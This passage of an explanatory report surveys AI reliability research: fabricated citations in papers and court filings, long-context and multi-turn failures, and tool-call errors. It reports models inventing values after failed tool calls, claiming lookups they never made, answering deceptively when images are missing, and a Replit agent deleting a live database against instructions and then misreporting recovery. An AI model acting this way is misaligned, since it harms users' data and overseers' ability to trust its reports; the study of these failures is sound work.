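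This method would also count as hallucination any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match. A study in *The Lancet* suggests that the true number could be much lower. It checked 97.1 million biomedical references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) reports that the rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. With about 39 checked references per paper, the 2026 rate is roughly 0.015% of references, an eighteenth of the 0.27% in the table.

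Part of the gap probably comes from what each team checked. The *Lancet* team verified only references with a standard identifier, such as a DOI, and an invented paper may well lack one. The team also had to judge each reference individually before calling it fabricated, which encourages caution. The true figure for biomedicine may lie between the two estimates, but both studies found a steep rise.

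The *Lancet* study began with a mistake by its lead author, Maxim Topaz, who researches medical AI at Columbia University. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked the references, but a journal editor still found one that the chatbot had invented.

An audit can also greatly overstate the number of fabricated citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) first reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. Most of these "phantoms" were errors by the program that read the papers' PDF files. A second audit, using the original bibliographies, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The baseline in the larger audit should remove most errors of this kind if its program misreads old and new papers about equally often.

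*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in 20 papers (0.28%) at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers (2.59%) in 2025.

### Invented cases in court

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The filing cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also produced.

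The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions. Some entries concern people who represented themselves.

The database held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, the legal-technology company Vaquill reported. That is about five new cases a day since May, up from fewer than four a day over the year before. A separate British list, which also includes suspected cases, reached 100 in late October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

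These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Courts have also learned to look for fake citations, so some of the growth probably reflects better detection. But the database misses any fake case that neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer looks up.

### Why are there more fake citations if models have improved?

Much of the evidence from real use concerns older models. The data for the 111-million-reference audit end in August 2025, before the release of any model in the AA-Omniscience comparison of September 2026. Even the latest papers in the audit may contain references collected a year before publication. Turner gives an example of this delay in AI research. A *PLOS One* study from April 2026 found that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but it tested GPT-4o, a model from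 2024. Court decisions also come some time after the filings they discuss.

People may also keep using older or cheaper models after better ones appear, though there is evidence that software companies don't. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most AI traffic on Vercel, a platform for web developers, runs on models less than two months old. But a software team can often switch models by changing one setting, while a student or self-represented litigant gets whatever model a free chatbot provides, which may be a small one with web search switched off.

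The HalluHard results show that search matters a great deal, but it hasn't stopped the growth in fake references. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. These tools made it easier to get a reference list from a model.

The number of fake references can rise even when models become much more accurate, if use grows enough. Suppose 10,000 authors each take 20 references from a model that invents 20% of them. Together they add 40,000 fakes to the literature. If 200,000 authors later do the same with a model that invents only 2%, they add 80,000. Most users would rightly find the second model far more reliable, even though its use produced twice as many fakes.

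Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. If a model invents 1% of its references and an author takes all 50 of a paper's references from it without checking, the paper has a 39% chance of containing at least one fake. This fits the audit, where many papers each contain a few fake references.

The percentages are also shares of different things. Experiments between 2023 and 2025 found that models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they generated. The share in published papers is at most about 2%, because authors find most references themselves and remove some of the fakes. Benchmarks produce higher figures because their designers choose hard questions and, for AA-Omniscience, remove those that have become easy. Claude Fable 5.2's 12% therefore doesn't show how often it would get an easy question wrong, such as the capital of France.

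If the newest models invent almost no references, the number of new fakes should start to fall once these models have replaced the older ones and the backlog of papers and court filings has cleared. A continued rise through 2027 would suggest that the laboratory test misses something about how people use these systems.

Even if models invented fewer titles, there would still be the harder problem of real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for. Zhao and colleagues think this error is more common than invented titles, but their audit can't detect it because it only checks whether the cited papers exist.

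## Why do models lose track of long inputs and long conversations?

A model can have access to the right source and still answer wrongly. Suppose the passenger with the bereavement question gave a travel date in the first message and has been chatting with the airline's assistant for an hour since. The conversation may have outgrown the context window, so the application cut the first message or replaced it with a summary that omits the date. A better model can't fix that, because the date never reaches it. The message may instead still be in the window, but the model overlooks it among pages of fare conditions. Or the passenger may have changed the date twice, and the model uses an old one.

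Larger context windows reduce how often messages are cut, but they help much less when a model has all the text and uses the wrong part of it.

### How attention divides its weight

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to bring information forward from earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads working in parallel. At each step, a head scores every token in the window for its relevance to the current position. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%, then passes on a weighted average of the information at those tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on the evidence, meaning the text that holds the answer, as:

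weight = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^sⱼ)

Here s is the score of the evidence and the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of all the other tokens.

Because attention weights must add up to 100%, every added token takes a little from the rest. If an attention head scores the evidence, here a single token, 8 points above neutral text, the evidence counts for as much as e⁸, or about 2,981, neutral tokens. It gets about 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only 3% among 100,000. In the 1,000-token case, one competing passage with the same score, such as last year's refund rule, cuts the evidence's share from 75% to about 43%.

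| Lead of the evidence over neutral text | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens, one rival | 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens, one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 75% | 43% | 3% | 3% |
| 15 points | over 99% | 50% | 97% | 49% |

When the evidence scores 15 points above neutral text, adding 99,000 neutral tokens barely reduces its attention weight, but a single competing token that scores as high as the evidence still halves it. Whether length or competition does more damage therefore depends on how sharply a model's heads separate the evidence from everything else, which only experiments can show. A low weight in one head doesn't always mean the model misses the evidence, since another head may pick it up.

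### Finding a fact is now the easy part

In 2023, Nelson Liu and others found that models answered best when the evidence came at the beginning or end of a long prompt, and worse when it came in between. They called this "lost in the middle", and for a while it was the standard explanation for failures on long inputs.

The effect has largely faded in newer models. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 512,000 tokens. All five scored close to the maximum on recall tests, where the answer is a fact somewhere in the text. Even a small model can do this when nothing else in the text resembles the answer. In Liu's experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) found a fact placed at random in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text at least 96% of the time. Even if every failure had occurred in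 the middle third, accuracy there would have been at least 88%.

*LEAPS* also includes two kinds of task on which the same models do much worse. In state tracking, the model has to work out the final state after a long series of changes. In one test, it has to say where balls are after the cups covering them have been swapped many times. No sentence contains the answer, and one missed swap can make it wrong. If a model handled each swap correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get through 1,000 swaps without an error only 37% of the time. In pattern learning, the model has to infer a pattern from many examples, such as how a particular chess player tends to move.

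On three of the state-tracking tests (cups, piles of coins and a simulated market's order book), the commercial models often did no better at 512,000 tokens than simple baselines such as guessing. Open-weight models scored above 90% on recall at 128,000 tokens but were also close to the baselines on the new tasks. Some scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Raising the open models' limit on intermediate text from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved their scores, but the scores then levelled off. One Qwen model listed the swaps one at a time until it reached the token limit, and never gave an answer.

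Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, but a deployed assistant could often write a short program to do the counting. The commercial models tested are also older than Claude Fable 5.2, which probably does better. Still, near-perfect recall is a poor predictor of whether a model can follow a booking through twenty amendments.

### Does length itself do the damage?

A longer state-tracking test also has more steps, so a lower score doesn't show that length alone is harmful. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length by padding short problems. They put the information needed for a problem first, then up to 30,000 tokens of filler, then the question. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, programming and adding up three numbers from a list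 of 50.

In a separate test, they checked whether the models could find the information by asking them to recite it word for word. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, as well as it did without padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

The essays used as filler might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space, but accuracy still fell. It also fell when they moved the information right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, though it still counted towards the position of later tokens. Llama's score on programming problems dropped from 57% to 7%.

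Liu disputes this explanation with a simpler task. Each text contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to supply the code. The rest of the text is either neutral filler or more sentences of the same form, some of which give a different code for the river.

| | Du and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a problem using information given earlier | Copy a four-digit code |
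| Main models | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters |
| Longest input | About 30,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens, but 2,048 in the main analysis |
| Filler | Essays, blank space, masked tokens | Neutral text, rival statements, masked tokens |
| Result | Accuracy falls even when the model can recite the information | Neutral text costs little, and contradictions cost most of the accuracy |

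With inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, one model's accuracy was 96–100% with neutral text and 11–21% with rival statements. Liu also measured how much weight the most relevant attention heads put on the evidence. Across 126,473 trials on the five models, that weight explained 35–58% of the variance in loss (here, how much less probable the right code became), while text length explained only 2–8%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed near zero until the weight on the evidence fell to about 35%, then rose steeply.

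These percentages may understate the importance of length. All 126,473 trials used between 512 and 2,048 tokens, a range too narrow to show much effect of length. On the two models tested between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention again predicted the loss far better than length did, but that range is also only fourfold. Liu also notes that the experiments did not alter attention directly, so they can't show that low attention caused the errors.

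A bigger problem is that the most harmful rivals contradict the evidence. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7305, nothing in the text marks either as correct, and even a perfect reader could only guess. Statements about other keys, such as the code of some other noun, hardly mattered in short texts. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, that contradictions are very harmful. This is still useful to an airline whose document store holds three versions of the refund policy, although real policies usually carry dates.

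Liu's strongest point is that the accuracy lost when filler is masked does not measure the effect of length. In the code-copying task, masking neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not lower it when visible. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which does not occur in training. Blank space is also a doubtful baseline. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of it lowered one small model's accuracy from 59% to 36%, while the same amount of ordinary text lowered it only to 57.5%.

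Liu's criticism doesn't apply to the remaining experiments, which used essays. Solving a problem also takes more than copying a number, and Liu accepts that length may hurt reasoning. The two sets of results are compatible if small models can look up a fact in a long text fairly easily but have more trouble reasoning with it.

Neither study shows much about large models. Du and colleagues tested three commercial models, but only with blank space as padding. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple choice, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. A Claude model lost 68 points on multiple choice, but the published table has identical rows for two of Claude's other tasks, so its figures may contain a copying error.

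The newer *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning over graphs hidden in long texts. Between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the 11-point drop could be real but too small for the test to confirm. The type of filler, such as essays, code or encyclopedia text, also made little difference. The shortest input in this comparison was 200,000 tokens, so the comparison would miss any decline that occurs at shorter lengths.

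The pattern-learning results in *LEAPS* are the best reason to think that long inputs still hurt newer models. More examples should make a pattern easier to learn, but scores eventually fell as examples accumulated. Either length or competition among the examples could explain the drop, because each new example is also one more that the model can confuse with the others.

### Requirements that arrive over several turns

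Models can perform worse in a conversation long before the context window is full. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the pieces came as a list in a single message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording accounts for little of the drop.

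Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early in a conversation, made assumptions about missing details and then relied too heavily on their first attempt. In one problem, the user asks how long it will be before Jay, who is making snowballs, is ready. The user then adds, in separate messages, that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will give three hours, but the right answer is five, because melting reduces the rate to 12 an hour. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so a version of "lost in the middle" also occurred in conversations.

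The models became much less consistent but only a little less capable. Each model attempted every task ten times. Scores near the top of a model's range fell by 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' word choice barely helped, because early differences in a conversation still led to different endings.

The simulation was harsh in that few users spread a request over so many turns, but two turns were enough to cause the problem. The scoring was generous, because models could make several attempts and needed only one to be right.

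The drop is smaller in newer models but still large. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same kinds of task in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found a drop of 19 points for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses a simulated user who also changes details and switches tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved from a single message and after six such changes.

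| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

The mathematics problems are easy for all four models, which makes their losses there more striking. The software figures rest on only 50 tasks.

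The number of turns explains little of the drop in performance when users change their requirements during a conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on dialogues in which the user replaces or withdraws earlier requirements. The models fully solved 58–64% of tasks from a single message, but only 18–26% after the dialogues with the most changes. In a separate comparison, the average score was 78 out of 100 for a single message and 47 when the requirements kept changing. It was 73 when the user stated the final requirements at once and then only confirmed them for the same number of turns. Extra turns therefore account for about 4 of the 31 points lost.

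Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, reach a similar conclusion with three small models and yes-or-no questions. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved in conversations of up to 21 turns. The worst exception was Qwen2.5 in conversations where earlier turns pushed it towards the wrong answer. As those conversations grew longer, it made more mistakes and answered "I don't know" less often.

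Scores also decline in real conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' actual questions, GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on the first question and 59 on later ones. But this test has no single-message version for comparison, and some of the drop may come from harder follow-up questions.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation, arguing that models have the ability but misread what users want. Adding a separate component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions reduced the losses considerably. This explanation fits the finding that a model's best runs stay good. But misreading can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhang and colleagues gave a model the exact final requirements at the end of a conversation, it still scored 23 points below its single-message result.

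### Which remedies work?

Two of these studies tested remedies, each on its own conversations. Both sets of scores are out of 100, but the tasks differ, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| What the model received | GPT-4o (Laban and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-122B (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 93 | 78 |
| The conversation alone | 59 | 37 |
| The conversation, with all requirements restated at the end | 77 | 55 |
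| The conversation, with earlier requirements restated at every turn | 65 | – |
| A rolling summary of the conversation | – | 35 |
| A compacted history | – | 39 |
| The conversation plus an automatic list of current requirements | – | 47 |

Restating everything at the end recovered roughly half the loss in both studies. An application can rarely do this reliably, because any turn could be the last, and after many changes it may be unclear which requirements still hold. Restating the requirements at every turn is more practical but recovered only about a fifth of GPT-4o's loss.

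Summarising saves space but barely improved the answers. A summary can keep both the old travel date and the new one, leaving the model to choose between them. It can also keep conclusions that depended on the old date, such as a hotel booking for the wrong night. The automatic list helped more because a second model removed withdrawn requirements and anything derived from them. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference between the list and simple recaps that used as much computation, so careful restatement may matter more than the format.

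Trimming the model's own earlier answers from a conversation has mixed effects. Li and colleagues replaced each one with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model produce its final answer again. Of 595 failed conversations, 51% then succeeded, but 15% of the 1,329 that had originally succeeded now failed. Tool-call tasks improved most, while programming got worse, presumably because an earlier draft of the code is often worth keeping. Some of the failed conversations would have succeeded on a second try anyway, though a smaller check on one model found gains beyond those from retrying alone.

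For long documents, Du and colleagues had the model first copy out the relevant passages, then answer from those passages alone. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essay text, this raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a harder set of document questions. The method fails when the model copies the wrong passage, and it would be risky for a contract in which one clause overrides another.

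Retrieval shortens the input too, but it has to build a search query from the conversation. A message such as "I meant the other flight" makes a poor query. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven retrieval methods. Spreading a question over several turns lowered answer scores by 12% when the query contained all the user's messages, and by 16% when it contained only the latest. Even when the system found every supporting passage, the answers scored 11.6 points lower than when the whole question came in one turn. Restating earlier turns removed the loss completely only for retrieval systems that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords.

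Starting a new conversation and putting everything in one message is the simplest and most effective remedy in these experiments. GPT-4o scored 91 when it received the pieces as a single list in a new conversation, compared with 77 when the same list came at the end of the old one. The 14-point difference comes from leaving the old exchange, with its wrong guesses, in the context window. A person can start a new chat whenever the old one goes wrong. An airline could do something similar by storing the current date, fare and passenger in the booking record and having the assistant read that record before it acts, but this works only if the assistant calls the right tool to fetch it.

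## How do tool calls go wrong?

A booking record helps only if the assistant looks it up and uses what it finds. Suppose a passenger writes, "Please move my flight to Friday", and the airline's assistant has tools for finding bookings, changing flights and issuing refunds. Handling the request takes seven steps, and each can fail in a different way.

| Step | What happens | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
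| Read the tool descriptions | The model receives each tool's name, purpose and inputs | It mistakes the refund tool for a way to change flights |
| Decide whether to call a tool | The model requests a lookup or answers directly | It states the fare rules from memory |
| Choose a tool | The model names one of the available functions | It names a function that doesn't exist |
| Fill in the arguments | The model supplies the values the function needs | It picks the wrong Friday |
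| Run the call | The application runs the function | The booking system times out |
| Read the result | The result enters the context window | The model overlooks a change fee |
| Report to the passenger | The model produces its reply | It confirms a change that failed |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. One of those papers introduced ToolScan, a 2024 test that sorts tool errors into seven types. Making too few calls and repeating a call are errors in deciding whether to call a tool. Inventing a function name is an error in choosing the tool. When filling in the call, the model can get argument names, types or values wrong, and invalid formatting can make an otherwise correct call fail.

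All seven types concern the call itself, so an assistant could avoid them all and still misreport the result. Ordinary software can catch some of them, such as an unknown function name or a badly formatted date, but not a correctly formatted date for the wrong Friday.

Sometimes the user hasn't given a value that a function needs. In NoisyToolBench, another 2024 test in the review, models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one. The NoisyToolBench paper attributes this to next-token training, which favours a likely continuation over a question. Newer models don't always ask either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in a test of health conversations. An airline can limit the harm by showing the passenger the exact date and fee before it runs the call.

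### Similar scores, different failures

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that differs from the one the model probably saw in training. This shows when a model reports, for example, a remembered share price instead of the one the tool returned. The other 250 tasks come with the same tools but need none of them.

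A program and two language models label each response, and the majority decides. The four failure labels are skipping a necessary tool, ignoring its result, adding invented details to the result, and calling a tool unnecessarily. The main score, the clean-use rate, is the share of the 750 tool tasks on which the model calls the right tool and uses what it returns. xAI's Grok 4.3 scored highest at 86.33%, but its lead over the runner-up (84.11%) was not statistically significant.

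| Model | Clean use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called a tool unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |

The clean-use rate is what remains after subtracting skipped tools, ignored results and invented details, so models with very different mixtures of these failures can have the same score. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same rate, but Qwen skips the tool more often, while GPT-5.4-Mini ignores the result about eight times as often as Qwen does. A developer could reduce Qwen's skipped calls by forcing a lookup for every question about a price. That would do little to reduce GPT-5.4-Mini's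 ignored results, and comparing each answer with what the tool returned would work better for those.

The score also leaves out the 250 tasks that need no tool. Llama-3.1-70B scores close to Qwen2.5-7B, yet it called a tool on 78% of those tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B never did. The larger Qwen2.5-72B never did either, so the difference probably comes from training more than size. An unnecessary call matters more when it issues a refund than when it runs a search, which only wastes a second or two.

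Skipping the tool call was the most common failure on tool tasks for every model except the small Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these skips may be an artefact of the test, since Soni capped each response at 1,024 tokens and a reasoning model could reach that limit before calling the tool. The tasks also deliberately used tool results that conflicted with the model's memory, so models probably ignore results less often in ordinary use. The conflict seems to matter most in finance, where the median model ignored 12.2% of results by the labelling program's strict count, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity.

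Soni left another model, glm-4-9b, out of the ranking because it never made a valid call on the tool tasks. In several replies it still credited a tool by name and gave plausible figures. A user would have had no way to tell that the model hadn't looked anything up.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

Soni's tools always returned a usable value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied correct calls that return nothing useful. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values held in fictional systems, such as an account balance or a flight's status. The software forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable result, so retrying couldn't help.

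The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a larger Gemini model judged the replies. Two kinds of reply counted as dishonest, whether or not the model had anything like intent. A fabrication presents a value without a warning, such as a balance of $4,182.30 when the tool returned "#Zx!!". An unfaithful refusal withholds the value and gives a false reason, such as saying the assistant can't access account balances when it has a tool to do so.

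The main analysis covers the 688 requests that the tools were designed to answer. When the model was instructed to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of its replies were dishonest, and nearly all of these were fabrications. The rate of dishonest replies depended heavily on what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Status shown to the model | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
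| A value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |
| Garbled text | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0% |

None of the 172 replies to tool calls with an "error" status was dishonest. When the status was "OK", the model had to work out from the content that something was wrong, and it often didn't.

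The 45% figure probably overstates the danger of redacted values, because repeating an unusable value counts as fabrication. "Your balance is [REDACTED]" would be included, although it would puzzle a customer more than mislead them. An invented balance or last week's flight status is worse because it looks like a normal answer.

Removing the instruction to rely on the tool lowered the dishonest share only to 10.2%. Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard instructions from three software packages for building agents. The rates ranged from 12.1% for smolagents to 24.7% for CrewAI, although the CrewAI test used a somewhat different procedure. None of the nine packages they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

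The most effective remedy was a short addition to the instructions. It required the model to output a line reading either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and listed the cases that count as failure. Dishonest replies fell from 97 of the 688 to 6. Adding only an instruction to check the result left 45 dishonest replies, and replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check it left 31. Sethi and colleagues argue that the status line works because it gives the model something it may write instead of an answer. The same addition cut CrewAI's rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the systems they held back for testing.

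An application can read the status line and withhold any reply marked "FAILED". Over 99% of those replies were honest about the failure, whereas nearly half of the replies without a status line contained fabrications. But every tool result in the experiment was a failure, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have looked perfect. A developer would need to test the same instruction on working tools to find out how many good results it makes the model reject.

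Fixing the tool may be safer than relying on the model to notice a bad result. If a balance isn't a number, or a flight status is a week old, a few lines of code can replace the result with an explicit error before the model receives it. Sethi and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. Their results suggest it would work well, at least for failures a programmer can anticipate.

### Questions about missing images

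In a similar test with missing files, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counted how often a model answered anyway. It also asked questions that required web browsing while the browsing tool returned only errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that o3 failed both tests badly and that GPT-5 did far better. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has the results for the next two models.

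| Model | Deceptive replies, image missing | Deceptive replies, browsing tool broken |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, flexible answer format | 54% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, strict answer format | 89% | (same test) |

GPT-5 improved after OpenAI trained it to avoid this failure, giving it tasks with disabled tools or missing content and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish. The improvement on broken tools lasted through GPT-5.2, but when images were missing and the answer format was strict, GPT-5.2 did about as badly as o3. The two documents may not have used identical versions of the test, so comparisons within each document are safer than comparisons between them.

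OpenAI partly blames prompts such as "Only output an integer", which don't let the model say that the image is missing. The status line's success fits this explanation, since in both cases the model did better when the required format let it report a failure. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time when the format was flexible.

OpenAI chose these prompts because they tend to cause the failure. In samples of real ChatGPT traffic, its monitors flagged 7.7% of GPT-5.1's replies and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's as deceptive, which includes false claims about what a tool returned. A model can therefore improve a great deal in ordinary use while getting worse in one situation. A company whose software requires the model to return only a number for every invoice image should test that situation itself.

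### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

Many tasks need dozens of tool calls. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-call task finishes without an error only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. The result can change a lot if either assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Every step has a 1% error rate, with no repairs | 61% |
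| The same, but the model repairs four in five errors | 90% |
| Half of all tasks have a 2% error rate per step and the rest have none | 68% |
| The error rate rises from 1% to 3% after step 25, with no repairs | 36% |

Recovery helps because many tool errors are obvious. If the assistant sends a date in the wrong format, the booking system returns an error message and the assistant can correct the call. A silent error is harder to repair. If the assistant opens the wrong Mr Smith's booking at step 3, every later call may run on that booking without producing any odd results.

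When errors depend on each other, the simple formula can underestimate or overestimate how often tasks finish. If errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, the other tasks finish more often than it predicts. Tasks finish less often than predicted if one mistake makes the next more likely, or if a long history of tool results makes the model less accurate.

The formula explains why small gains in accuracy matter so much. If the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%, and the number of steps a model can complete half the time rises tenfold, from about 69 to about 693. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, the research group METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The large effect of small accuracy gains is probably part of the reason for this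 rapid progress.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in realistic software, across 32 applications. In one task, the agent finds students' programming homework in an email inbox, runs the programs, and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in the course system based on each student's latest submission. A separate script checks the final state of the software.

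The best model of late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 38.6% of the time and took about 20 turns per task. Current models would probably score much higher. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by the number of turns that models usually took, and success was no lower in the longest group than in the middle one. The failures therefore don't fit a pattern of independent, unrepaired errors, in which a 38.6% success rate over 20 turns would mean that about 95% of turns succeed. Some models seemed to fail because they stopped before looking at everything they needed.

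Repeated attempts also show that errors depend on the task. If Claude had the same 38.6% chance of success on every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 77% of tasks and all three times on 6%. The actual figures were 52% and 20%, so it reliably did some tasks and consistently failed others. On roughly a third of the tasks, results varied between attempts, which is a serious problem for a company that needs the same request to work every day.

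Toolathlon offers some evidence that models can recover from tool errors. Models that caused more errors while running tools did not have significantly lower success rates overall, perhaps because error messages show the model how the tool works. For most models, though, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without them. Harder tasks may cause both the errors and the failures, so this comparison doesn't show how much errors reduce success. Most models also succeeded less often in runs with very long tool results, which made up roughly 15–35% of runs depending on the model.

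In *CostBench*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can find the cheapest sequence of tool calls. Each travel-planning task has several steps, and some tools combine neighbouring steps into a single call. Prices vary at random, so the agent has to compare sequences. GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence 95.5% of the time on five-step tasks, but less than 75% of the time on the hardest tasks, which were only a few steps longer.

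Independent errors can't easily explain that drop, because at GPT-5's five-step rate, its success would take about 31 steps to fall to 75%. A likelier reason is that choosing a route gets harder as tasks get longer. If every run of neighbouring steps has a combined tool, a five-step task allows up to 15 routes and an eight-step task up to 127. When prices changed partway through without notice, GPT-5's success rate fell to about 35%, so it often failed to adjust its plan.

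A model can score low on this test and still get the traveller the right hotel. GPT-4o took the cheapest route on only 14% of five-step tasks but reached the right outcome on 90%. Whether that is good enough depends on what the calls cost. Qian and colleagues tested only models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may well plan better.

### When a mistaken call does damage

Unlike a wrong sentence in a reply, a wrong tool call can do harm immediately, without anyone acting on it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database during a freeze on changes, after he had told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

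The agent ran a destructive command without permission and then gave a false report about the consequences. The false report could have done more harm than the command if Lemkin had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments could not reach customers' data.

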